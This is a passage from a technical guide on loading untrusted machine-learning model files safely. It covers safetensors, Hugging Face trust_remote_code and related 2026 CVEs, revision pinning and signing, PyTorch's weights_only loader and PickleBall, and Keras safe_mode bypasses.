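    header.pop("__metadata__", None)
    for name, info in header.items():
        start, end = info["data_offsets"]
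        f.seek(8 + length + start)
        if fingerprint(f.read(end - start)) not in originals:
            print("no match:", name)
```

The user should run this script in a new process, ideally on a different machine from the one that did the conversion. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as PyTorch storing an array in a different order or two arrays sharing one block of numbers. The script can't detect whether the conversion swapped the names of two arrays, so it is worth running the new model on a few inputs with known answers. A perfect match shows only that the new file contains the publisher's numbers, so if the publisher trained the model to misbehave, the converted model will too.

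### How far adoption has gone

Safetensors is now common but has not replaced pickle. Of the popular Hugging Face repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, 44.9% contained a pickle model and 21% had only pickle. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, so even well-known publishers do not always offer a safer format.

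Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion downloads a month, far more than those with only safetensors or GGUF. Some users will have loaded the safetensors copy, because Hugging Face's Transformers library loads it by default when both are present, but the download figures don't show how many. Transformers users can ensure that they load safetensors by passing `use_safetensors=True`, which makes loading fail if the repository has no safetensors weights.

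No later survey appears to repeat this count. The nearest figure is from Düzgün's scan, in which GGUF repositories made up about 7% of the hub, but it doesn't show whether pickle has declined. Safetensors has at least gained institutional support. SecurityBrief reports that the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, now hosts the project.

### `trust_remote_code` and the files beside the weights

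A safetensors file contains arrays but not the code for calculating with them. The Transformers library already includes that code for well-known designs, so their repositories need only a configuration file with the design's name and dimensions. The developer of a new design also has to supply the code, usually as Python files in the repository.

Transformers runs the Python files supplied with a model, such as `modeling_*.py` and `configuration_*.py`, only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads and imports them, which gives them the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs. They get this access whatever format the weights are in, as the fake Qwen2 campaign showed.

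Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted how many repositories on five hubs include such code:

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 of about 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 of about 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 of about 69,000 |
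| PyTorch Hub | 100% | All 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | All 16 |

A user can therefore leave the setting off and still load the great majority of models on Hugging Face. The exceptions include important models such as DeepSeek-R1, which Siddiq and colleagues use as their example. New designs often need custom code until Transformers supports them, so the earliest users are the most exposed.

The researchers then traced which of 128,487 Python files the loading process could reach, and searched the resulting 67,009 for weaknesses. Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure habits in Python code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories that had custom code. Most of its findings were trivial, and 78% concerned a harmless statement used for testing. Semgrep, a similar tool, flagged 4.6%, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe deserialisation. A repository can thus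 offer its weights in safetensors and still include Python code that loads a pickle.

These percentages measure careless code and are only weak evidence of attacks. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, matched files in 7% of the repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Siddiq and colleagues also tried four scanners, including ModelScan, that Hugging Face uses or that are common in the field. None reported anything in the code that could run during loading, because they mainly examine serialised models. A clean scan of the weights therefore doesn't show that the Python files are safe.

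The hubs offer limited help. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning, and none ran custom code in a full sandbox. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution, which is practical for 16 repositories but not for two million. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean that anyone has checked their models.

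Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 online discussions among developers. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code=True` only allowed the library to read descriptive data. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model. The setting's name may contribute to the confusion, since it refers to trust but doesn't make clear that a stranger's program will run.

### When the safeguard failed

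Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should keep a repository's Python code from running. In 2026, researchers found at least five flaws that let that code run anyway, two in Transformers and three in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes the most serious of these flaws in Transformers. A field in a model's configuration file could name a second repository, and the library would download and run Python code from it even if the user had not allowed remote code. The field was meant to select a faster way to do one of the model's calculations. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that it affects only versions from 4.56.0 up to 5.3.0, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package.

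That condition matters when judging how many people were exposed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, but only 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The smaller figure is the better guide, though automated systems account for many downloads of both. Users were also slow to update, and vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix appeared in March 2026.

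INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes the other, simpler Transformers flaw, which concerns LightGlue, a design for matching points between two images. When loading a LightGlue model, the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file and used it in place of the user's setting. An attacker could therefore use that file to approve running remote code without the user's consent.

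*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) traces the Diffusers flaws to a common cause. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker needed only to make the two steps work from different information. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) covers three variants, including one in which the library skipped the check because the model was already on the user's disk. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* describes a case in which the library turned a missing setting into a filename and ran the file of that name if the repository had one.

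| Flaw | Library | What went wrong | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | The configuration file could make the library run code from another repository | 4.56.0 up to 5.3.0, with `kernels` installed |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | The model's configuration overrode the user's refusal | 5.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | The library checked the wrong repository or skipped the check | Before 0.38.0 |
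| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | A missing setting became the name of a file to run | 0.37.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | The repository could change between the check and the load | Before 0.38.0 |

Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the single place where the library loads custom code. This is stronger than patching each route separately, because any new route has to pass through the same check. Mascellino reports that Zafran Security, the company behind the research, also told Hugging Face about a similar flaw in Transformers, and that Hugging Face acknowledged it.

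Leaving the setting off is still worthwhile because it blocks the ordinary attack, but these flaws show that it can't be the only protection. OSV advises people who cannot update Diffusers to look for unexpected `.py` files before loading a local copy, which is sensible for any model that should contain only weights. Loading without a network connection would also have blocked the attacks that fetched code from another repository, unless the machine had already downloaded that code.

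### Pinning a revision and comparing hashes

Reading a repository's files protects the user only if the library then loads those same files. On Hugging Face, the owner can change a repository at any time, and the libraries download the latest version by default. The Mir2k attacker added the malicious template days after uploading the models.

A user can avoid later changes by pinning a revision, which means asking for one particular version. A branch name such as `main` is no use for this, because the owner can move it to new files. A commit hash, the long identifier that the hub gives each saved version, always refers to the same content:

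```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "publisher/model-name",
    revision="FULL_COMMIT_HASH",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

Pinning should also have prevented CVE-2026-45804. The attack depended on the repository changing in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests, and with a commit hash both requests would have returned the same version.

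Models with custom code need more care, because the code may be in a different repository from the weights. Transformers has a separate `code_revision` setting for that case, and a user who sets only `revision` may still get the newest code. The code can also download more files. Bandit found 3,803 unpinned downloads from the hub in custom code on Hugging Face. Anyone approving a repository's code should search it for such downloads first.

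Users can also compare a file's hash, calculated with a command such as `sha256sum model.safetensors`, with a published value. If that value comes from the same page as the file, a match shows only that the download is complete, because anyone who could replace the file could replace the value too. A hash from the publisher's own website, or one the user recorded after inspecting an earlier copy, is much better evidence that the file has not been replaced.

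A mismatch usually has a harmless cause. HackerNoon's *The Wild West of Hugging Face* describes an audit of about 2,500 models in which 16 files did not match their recorded hashes. In almost every case, the repository had delivered a small text file that pointed to the weights instead of delivering the weights. It is still best not to load a mismatched file, since a fresh download usually fixes an innocent error.

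### What a signature proves

A hash has to reach the user by a route that an attacker can't alter. A digital signature eases this problem, because the user needs to know only whose signature to expect and can then verify any number of files from that publisher.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a model-signing project. Its tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The publisher can sign with a private key or through Sigstore, which links the signature to an online identity, such as an email account or a company's automated build system, and records the signature in a public log. The recipient uses the tool to recalculate the hashes and check the signature against the expected identity.

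Signing the whole folder is important because a signature on the weights alone would remain valid if someone changed the chat template, the configuration file or a Python script. The attacks of 2026 used all three kinds of file.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key or identity signed exactly these files. This is most useful when an attacker has taken over a publisher's hub account, one of the threats that Siddiq and colleagues consider. The attacker could upload a modified model but could not sign it as the publisher without the publisher's key or identity. Users would notice the problem if they verified the signature, but not if they relied on the account's name or verified badge.

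The signature does not show that the files are safe, that the publisher's computers were free of malware when the model was built, or that the training data was sound. The Mir2k uploader could have signed both models, changed the templates and signed again, and every check would have passed. A publisher may also sign someone else's model without examining it.

The recipient also has to know which identity to expect. An account whose name closely resembles a well-known publisher's can produce a valid signature under its own name, and a tool that reports only "valid" would not reveal the difference. The expected identity should come from the publisher's own website or an earlier verified release, because the person who uploaded a fake model also controls the instructions posted with it.

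## Loading PyTorch files with an allowlist

If a model exists only as a pickle, a user can load it with PyTorch's restricted loader by passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`. The loader runs the file on a reduced pickle machine that can use only a short allowlist of callables. This works well for files that contain only weights, but some legitimate models need other callables, and library developers have often responded by turning the loader off.

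### What `weights_only=True` accepts

When a file names a callable, the reduced machine looks up the name in its allowlist instead of importing the callable, and raises an error if the name isn't there. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* says that the loader cannot import anything dynamically while it reads a file. A malicious file therefore can't call functions outside the allowlist or run a module's top-level statements by importing the module.

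The original allowlist was very short. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* describes a loader that accepted simple Python types, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with tensors, their storage and a few related PyTorch classes. The current list still covers little more than what is needed to load a dictionary of plain tensors.

A PyTorch version of the earlier `print` example shows the effect:

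```python
import torch

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

torch.save(Greeting(), "greeting.pt")
torch.load("greeting.pt", weights_only=True)
```

The last line raises an error that names `print`, without printing "hello". With `weights_only=False`, the same line prints "hello". The restricted loader stops at the instruction that looks up the function, before the one that would call it. Its error is therefore more reassuring than one from the unrestricted loader, which may come after a payload has run.

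PyTorch (2022) introduced the option in version 1.13, released on 28 October 2022, but left it off by default. From version 2.4, programs showed a warning about the coming change. PyTorch (2025) turned the option on by default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, and called this an important security improvement. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement on PyTorch's developer forum, illustrates the danger with a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, disrupted training on a large cluster of machines, partly by putting malicious code in model checkpoints.

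The default doesn't apply if a program sets `weights_only=False` or passes its own pickle module to `torch.load`. It also doesn't affect other loading functions, such as `torch.export.load` or Python's own `pickle.load`. A user who wants the protection should set `weights_only=True` explicitly, which also works in versions of PyTorch that have the option but leave it off by default.

### When the loader refuses an honest model

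When PyTorch refuses to load a file, the error message begins with "Weights only load failed" and names the callable that was not on the allowlist. The error shows only that the file uses something unusual, not that it is malicious. According to mikaylagawarecki, a file that contains a whole model as a Python object will fail to load, and files with NumPy arrays or specialised tensors will need additions to the allowlist.

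The error message lists two ways to continue. The first is to load the file again with `weights_only=False`, which removes the protection and allows any code a stranger put in the file to run. The message includes a warning to do this only if the source is trusted, but this is also the easier option and will probably work at once.

The second is to permit the missing callable. The following code lists everything in a file that the loader would refuse, without loading the file:

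```python
import torch

print(torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt"))
```

Suppose the result is `['argparse.Namespace']`. This is a simple class from Python's standard library that many training scripts use to hold their settings. The user can permit it for a single load:

```python
import argparse

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([argparse.Namespace]):
    model = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
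```

The permission ends with the indented block. A similar function, `add_safe_globals`, permits the callable until the program ends or clears the list, so files loaded later can use it too.

The list of missing callables can be incomplete because PyTorch produces it by reading the file, and some types appear only during loading. PyTorch's documentation gives NumPy's number types as an example. A user may therefore permit everything on the list and still get a second error for one more type.

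Permitting a callable usually lets the file call it with any arguments. A class that only holds settings is of little use to an attacker, but a function that runs text as code, opens files or fetches other functions by name could undo the protection, even if it comes from a respected library. The user should look up each name in the library's own source code or documentation. Instructions on a model page to permit a particular function are not evidence that it is safe, because the attacker may have written them.

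If the file contains a whole model, PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False`. It is better to ask the publisher for a file with only the weights. If none is available, the user should load the model only on a disposable, isolated machine.

### Libraries that switch it off

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had at least one model that needed entries missing from the default allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025.

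This percentage counts every repository with at least one file that the restricted loader refuses. Kellas and colleagues also saw fine-tuned language models whose publishers had uploaded their training settings as an extra pickle file. Users can skip such a file and load only the weights, so the share of models that are unusable with the restricted loader may be lower than 15.4%.

Many users never see the refusal, because they load the model through another library. The `ner-english-fast` model, for example, comes with instructions to use the flair library's `SequenceTagger.load` function. Flair's models use callables that PyTorch does not permit, so flair's developers made the function pass `weights_only=False`. A user who follows the instructions therefore gets an unrestricted load with no warning from PyTorch, even in its latest version. The user has to rely on a scanner, and Hugging Face's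 scanner flags this model even though it is harmless.

The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, a setting that a program inherits when it starts, can override this choice. When it is set to `1`, every call to `torch.load` uses the restricted loader, even if a library's code specifies the unrestricted one. Loading a flair model should then fail with an error instead of proceeding without protection. Setting the variable is a convenient way to check whether an unfamiliar library depends on unrestricted loading, but it doesn't affect libraries that call Python's `pickle` directly.

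A second variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, turns off the restricted loader wherever a program has not set the option itself. Some people may have added it in 2025 to keep old programs working, so it is worth checking shared servers for it.

A library can also load a file unsafely when nobody intended to trust it. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes such a flaw, ZDI-26-523, in timm, a popular image-recognition library. The library did not properly validate the data in checkpoints, so a malicious checkpoint could run code with the user's permissions. Michael DePlante reported the flaw to Hugging Face on 5 February 2026, and Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it on 30 July. The advisory does not specify whether timm had turned off `weights_only`. Version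 1.0.26 of timm fixes the flaw, so users need to update timm as well as PyTorch.

### How PickleBall builds a longer list

PyTorch has one default allowlist for every model, while a user who permits callables by hand makes a separate one for each file. PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, makes one for each kind of model and automates most of the work. It relies on a benign file needing only the callables that rebuild the model and its parts. The source code of the library that made the model describes most of those parts, so PickleBall doesn't need the training program, which publishers don't usually release with a model.

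The analysis starts from the class of object that the library returns when it loads a model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Put that class in a queue.
2. Take the next class from the queue and check whether it has a `__reduce__` method, which names a function for rebuilding the object.
3. If it does, permit the file to import and call that function. Add the types of the function's arguments, and of any saved state, to the queue.
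4. If it doesn't, permit the file to import the class itself. Add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty. Each class enters the queue only once, so the process always ends.

The small tensor class described earlier, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights from a file, makes a good example. In Kellas and colleagues' code, a `Model` class has one attribute, which is a `Tensor`:

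| Class | Has `__reduce__`? | Added to permitted imports | Added to permitted calls | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No | `Model` | Nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | Yes | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | Nothing that needs a callable, because the argument is a filename |

A malicious version of this model might also reference `posix.system`, which runs operating-system commands. Nothing in either class leads to that function, so it is on neither list.

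PickleBall keeps separate lists of allowed imports and allowed calls because calls are more dangerous. A file may need to import a class only to create an empty instance of it, whereas a call runs a function on arguments that the file supplies. Separate lists also limit the damage from mistakes in the analysis. Python lets a variable hold different types at different times, so PickleBall can't always determine which types a model will contain, and its lists are often too long. For flair, it allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models in the researchers' tests used 34 imports and six calls.

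The lists can also be too short. If a file names a callable that isn't on the list of permitted imports, PickleBall replaces the callable with a stub and keeps loading. The stub is an empty object that records the name and raises a security error if anything tries to call or use it. Many models contain leftovers from training, such as the optimizer's settings, that aren't used for prediction. With stubs, such a model can load and work normally.

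Stubs also protect the user after loading. If an attacker attaches a forbidden function to a model under the name `predict`, the model may load, but calling `predict` runs a stub that raises an error.

### What PickleBall loaded and blocked

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. To find the harmless ones, they reviewed 400 popular Hugging Face models by hand and identified 16 suitable libraries. For each library, they then collected models with at least 100 downloads a month. They assumed these models were harmless, but checked scanner results and investigated unexpected callables. Two earlier studies, including Zhao and colleagues' search with MalHug, had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face. Kellas's team wrote the other two.

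PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, whichever library's allowlist it used. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all of them, while one scanner missed nine and the other missed 40. The loaders differed in how many harmless models they accepted. For PickleBall, the researchers counted a success only if the model gave the same answer to a test input as it did when loaded without restrictions.

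| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's whole advantage comes from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader always refused. For most of the other libraries, PickleBall made no difference. The totals depend heavily on how many models came from each library, so they don't predict what share of all pickle models either loader would accept. In the broader survey, where the researchers did not select for libraries with their own model classes, PyTorch's loader accepted a much larger share than 62.3%.

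Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models that used inconsistent names for the same class. For example, PickleBall had permitted `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but a file used the name `models.common.Conv`. One flair model and three PyAnnote models failed because they used objects that were missing from the class definition and that someone had attached after creating the model. Another PyAnnote model needed a callable from an older version of the library.

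The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but failed during a prediction, when the library opened another pickle that needed a forbidden callable. PyTorch's loader may have done better on MeloTTS partly because the researchers tested only whether it could load the models.

Stubs could hide a fault that one test input would miss, so the researchers ran larger tests on the models from the four libraries that needed stubs. All the models that PickleBall had loaded gave the same results as with unrestricted loading, and none accessed a stub.

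PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and has to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. Loading took a median of 1.75% (about 0.42 milliseconds) longer than with unrestricted pickle. Both measurements used a pickle machine written in Python. Programs normally use a faster one written in C, so the real slowdown is probably larger, but it is unlikely to matter for a model that takes seconds to load.

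The perfect score on malicious models calls for some caution because none of the models was designed to defeat an allowlist. Attackers wrote the 82 real ones for users who load pickle files without restrictions, and the researchers designed the other two to fool scanners. PickleBall does not stop a file from calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or with harmful arguments. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they leave open whether one is possible against PickleBall or PyTorch's loader.

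PickleBall is also harder to use than a PyTorch setting. The user has to know which class the file should contain, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their tools could analyse it. Much of PyTorch is written in C, which PickleBall can't analyse, so they reused PyTorch's own allowlist for that part. They suggest that library developers run the analysis for each release and publish the allowlist with it. The developers of a library such as flair could then stop asking users to load models without restrictions.

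### Flaws in the restricted loader

An allowlist protects the user only if every file goes through it and the loader has no serious bugs. PyTorch's loader has loaded some files without applying the allowlist, and it has also had serious bugs.

GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) describes the first failure, CVE-2025-32434, the TorchScript flaw that Zhou and Song found. TorchScript has its own engine, so the list of permitted callables offered no protection even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions up to and including 2.5.1 as affected, so even users who had turned the option on before it became the default were exposed. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, released almost three months before the advisory appeared in April 2025.

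The second failure, CVE-2026-24747, was in the reduced pickle machine. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not check that an instruction for filling in a dictionary was acting on a dictionary, or that a block of weights was as large as the file declared. A malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory, which might let an attacker run code. Changing the allowlist would not have prevented this, because the file did not need to name a forbidden callable.

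The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Turning memory corruption into a working attack usually takes more skill than naming a function in a pickle. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes a US government assessment from 30 January 2026 that lists no exploitation. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10, released on 21 January. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the Linux distribution's PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages as vulnerable, so people who install PyTorch from Debian may not have the fix.

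The protection that a user gets therefore depends on the version:

| PyTorch version | Restricted loader | Known flaws in it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Not available | Does not apply |
| 1.13 up to 2.6 | Off by default | CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.6 up to 2.10 | On by default | CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.10 and later | On by default | Neither of these two |

Version 2.10 is therefore the oldest version that makes sense for loading a file from a stranger, and a newer one is better. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.14 on 2 September. Since version 2.13, `torch.load` can also open safetensors files directly, so a program can accept the safer format without a separate library.

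In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed that an attacker can defeat PyTorch's allowlist by tampering with the surroundings of a module that the loader trusts. The paper describes this as the first attack to bypass the restricted loader, but CVE-2025-32434, whose advisory was by then more than a year old, had already allowed code to run with the restricted loader on. The claim could be true only if it means the first attack to abuse a name on the allowlist, since the earlier attack went around the list.

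An allowlist protects the user only if the code installed under each name is genuine, so PickleBall's lists have a similar weakness. The best protection is a clean Python environment, with PyTorch and its dependencies installed from their official sources at fixed versions. The user should keep the model's files out of any folder from which Python imports modules, and should not install a package just because the model's page lists it as a requirement. Anyone who suspects an installed module has been tampered with should rebuild the environment before loading the model, because the module's code can run as soon as any program imports it.

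## Loading Keras and scikit-learn files: what "safe" settings check

Keras and Skops both describe a model in JSON instead of pickle, and both offer a way of loading meant to stop untrusted files from running code. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws, three in each library, that let a file bypass these protections.

### How JSON becomes a model

A `.keras` archive describes the model in a file called `config.json`. Each layer has an entry like this one, for a layer with three outputs:

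```json
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "config": {"name": "scores", "units": 3, "activation": "relu"},
  "registered_name": null
}
```

Kovelamudi and Chollet explain that `module` and `class_name` identify the class, `config` holds the information needed to rebuild the object, and `registered_name` is for classes that developers wrote themselves. To load this entry, Keras finds the class `Dense` in `keras.layers` and passes the `config` values to its `from_config` method, which normally creates the layer by calling the class with those values. Entries can contain other entries, so a whole model is one entry with its layers inside.

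The module and class names specify what to import, as pickle's GLOBAL opcode does, and `config` supplies the arguments for the call. A user's safety therefore depends on which names the loader accepts.

### Lambda layers and `safe_mode`

The Python expression in a Lambda layer has no name that Keras could look up later, so Keras saves its bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python executes. Keras' *Lambda layer* page calls this method "fundamentally non-portable and potentially unsafe" and recommends writing a layer class for anything complicated. According to the security company Corgea, when Keras loads the layer, it decodes the saved text into bytes, turns the bytes into a Python code object and wraps that object in a function the model can call.

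The `safe_mode` argument of `load_model` is meant to block this, and TensorFlow's *load_model* gives its default as `True`. A harmless example shows the effect:

```python
import keras

model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input((1,)),
    keras.layers.Lambda(lambda x: print("hello") or x),
])
model.save("greeting.keras")
keras.models.load_model("greeting.keras")
```

The last line raises an error because the file contains bytecode. With `safe_mode=False`, the same line prints "hello" during loading, because Keras runs the expression to work out the shape of the layer's output. (The word also appears when the developer first builds the model, for the same reason.)

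According to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*, `safe_mode` rejects embedded Python code, which Keras marks with a special class name. The setting was therefore originally a denylist with one entry, and it did not block files that named a dangerous function already on the user's machine. Most malicious pickles work by naming such functions.

### A partial fix in 2023

Keras added `safe_mode` in version 2.13, released in 2023. In earlier versions, loading a model with a Lambda layer could run any code the layer contained. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) describes this problem, which is numbered CVE-2024-3660. Google did not consider it a vulnerability, because TensorFlow's documentation already warned that models are programs. The centre published it anyway to give users a reason to update, noting that people might expect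 a trusted library to run only its own code.

Updating to Keras 2.13 solved only part of the problem, because that version checked models in the new `.keras` format but not those in the older HDF5 and SavedModel formats.

### What the loader failed to check

CVE-2025-1550 let an attacker make Keras start another program during loading, even with `safe_mode` on and without a Lambda layer. The file's `config.json` could name any Python module and function, including those outside Keras, and supply the function's arguments. Keras treated the function as a layer without checking further. Version 3.9, released in March 2025, limits imports to a short allowlist of modules, most of them part of Keras.

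Digregorio and colleagues believe this was the first CVE for Keras's loader since Keras introduced `safe_mode`. The earlier lack of CVEs was poor evidence that the loader was secure. In January 2025, for instance, Keras's developers fixed an unsafe use of pickle in a rarely used weights format without publishing an advisory. Someone had reported it on a bug-bounty site eleven months earlier, apparently without success.

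The new allowlist had a gap because Keras includes functions that do much more than calculate. A Lambda layer can name an existing function instead of containing bytecode, and Digregorio and colleagues used one to call an internal Keras function that turns off `safe_mode`. Keras then loaded the rest of the file without protection (CVE-2025-9906). Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog had independently found that a model could use another built-in function to download a file to the user's disk (CVE-2025-8747).

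Version 3.11.0 fixes both. It accepts only objects of a type that Keras is designed to save, and it blocks several internal functions by name. The type check is more valuable, because the blocklist stops only the functions it names. According to Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, Keras now also applies `safe_mode` before it reads the file's configuration, so the file can't change the setting.

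CVE-2025-9905 was easy to exploit. When a user loaded an HDF5 file with `safe_mode=True`, `load_model` accepted the setting but never passed it to the code that reads HDF5. Any Lambda layer in the file ran without warning, as if the user had turned the protection off. The documentation said that the setting applied only to the newer format. But OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reports that the person who found the flaw informally asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. Version 3.11.3 applies `safe_mode` to HDF5 files as well.

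HiddenLayer found a similar omission in `TorchModuleWrapper`, a class that lets a Keras model contain a PyTorch component. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025) records that a malicious file using this class could run code despite `safe_mode`, and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 30 July, Keras published a fix on 13 August, and the public explanation followed on 17 October. In the two months between the fix and the explanation, anyone studying the code changes could have noticed the flaw, but ordinary users had no particular reason to update.

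### Flaws reported in 2026

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one Keras flaw for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026, excluding duplicates. The rise probably reflects growing interest from researchers more than worsening code. Several of the 2026 flaws exhaust the machine's memory or let an archive write files outside its intended folder, and others concern `safe_mode` directly.

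`TFSMLayer` is a Keras layer that runs a TensorFlow SavedModel. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reports that a `.keras` file could use this layer to load an attacker's SavedModel even with `safe_mode` on, and the attacker's code would then run during a prediction. A user who chose a `.keras` file to avoid the risky operations in SavedModels could therefore have run them anyway. NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, a copy of the release notes, states that Keras now blocks this layer from loading unless the user turns the protection off.

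Another flaw was that Keras 3.14 treated an unset `safe_mode` as "off" when it rebuilt a Lambda layer. `load_model` turns the protection on by default, so the flaw mainly affected programs that rebuild or copy individual layers with functions such as `keras.layers.deserialize` and `clone_model`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 3 July. Corgea's analysis of the source code found that version 3.15.0 treats everything except an explicit `False` as "on". Tools that convert or inspect uploaded models, which some people use as a precaution, are among the programs most likely to have been exposed.

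`TorchModuleWrapper` had the same problem with an unset value. The description in OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but the advisory's list of affected releases ends at 3.14.1 and gives 3.15.0 as a fixed version.

A model's weights can also expose private files. A `.keras` archive stores them in HDF5, which lets a file refer to data in another file. An attacker could use this feature to make Keras read a file from the user's disk and load its bytes as weights. GitLab explains that `safe_mode` offered no protection because it checks how Keras rebuilds objects but not how it reads weights. The attacker would still have to get the data back, for example from the model's predictions on a public service or from a copy that the user saved and shared.

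Keras's first fix for this was incomplete because HDF5 has more than one way to refer to another file. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* describes stricter checks that also cover old `.h5` models.

| Flaw | What Keras failed to check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | Bytecode in Lambda layers | 2.13, for `.keras` files only |
| CVE-2025-1550 | Whether a named function belonged to Keras | 3.9 |
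| CVE-2025-8747 | What Keras's own functions would do with the file's arguments | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Whether the file was turning `safe_mode` off | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Lambda layers in HDF5 files | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | PyTorch data inside a Keras model | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | A SavedModel outside the archive | 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-1669 | References from the weights to other files | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2, incompletely |
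| CVE-2026-12481 | Lambda layers when `safe_mode` was unset | 3.15.0 |
| GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444 | PyTorch data when `safe_mode` was unset | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

Version 3.15.0 is therefore a sensible minimum for anyone who has to load a stranger's Keras file, but many people use much older versions. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads in the three weeks after the release of 3.9.0. That version was downloaded most, followed by 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Both older versions date from 2023, and neither checks Lambda layers in HDF5 files.

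### Reading `config.json` first

Because the description is plain text, a user can list the names in it without loading the model or installing Keras:

```python
import json, zipfile

def show(node):
    if isinstance(node, dict):
        if "class_name" in node:
            detail = node.get("config")
            print(node.get("module"), node["class_name"],
                  detail if isinstance(detail, str) else "")
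        for value in node.values():
            show(value)
    elif isinstance(node, list):
        for value in node:
            show(value)

with zipfile.ZipFile("model.keras") as archive:
    show(json.loads(archive.read("config.json")))
```

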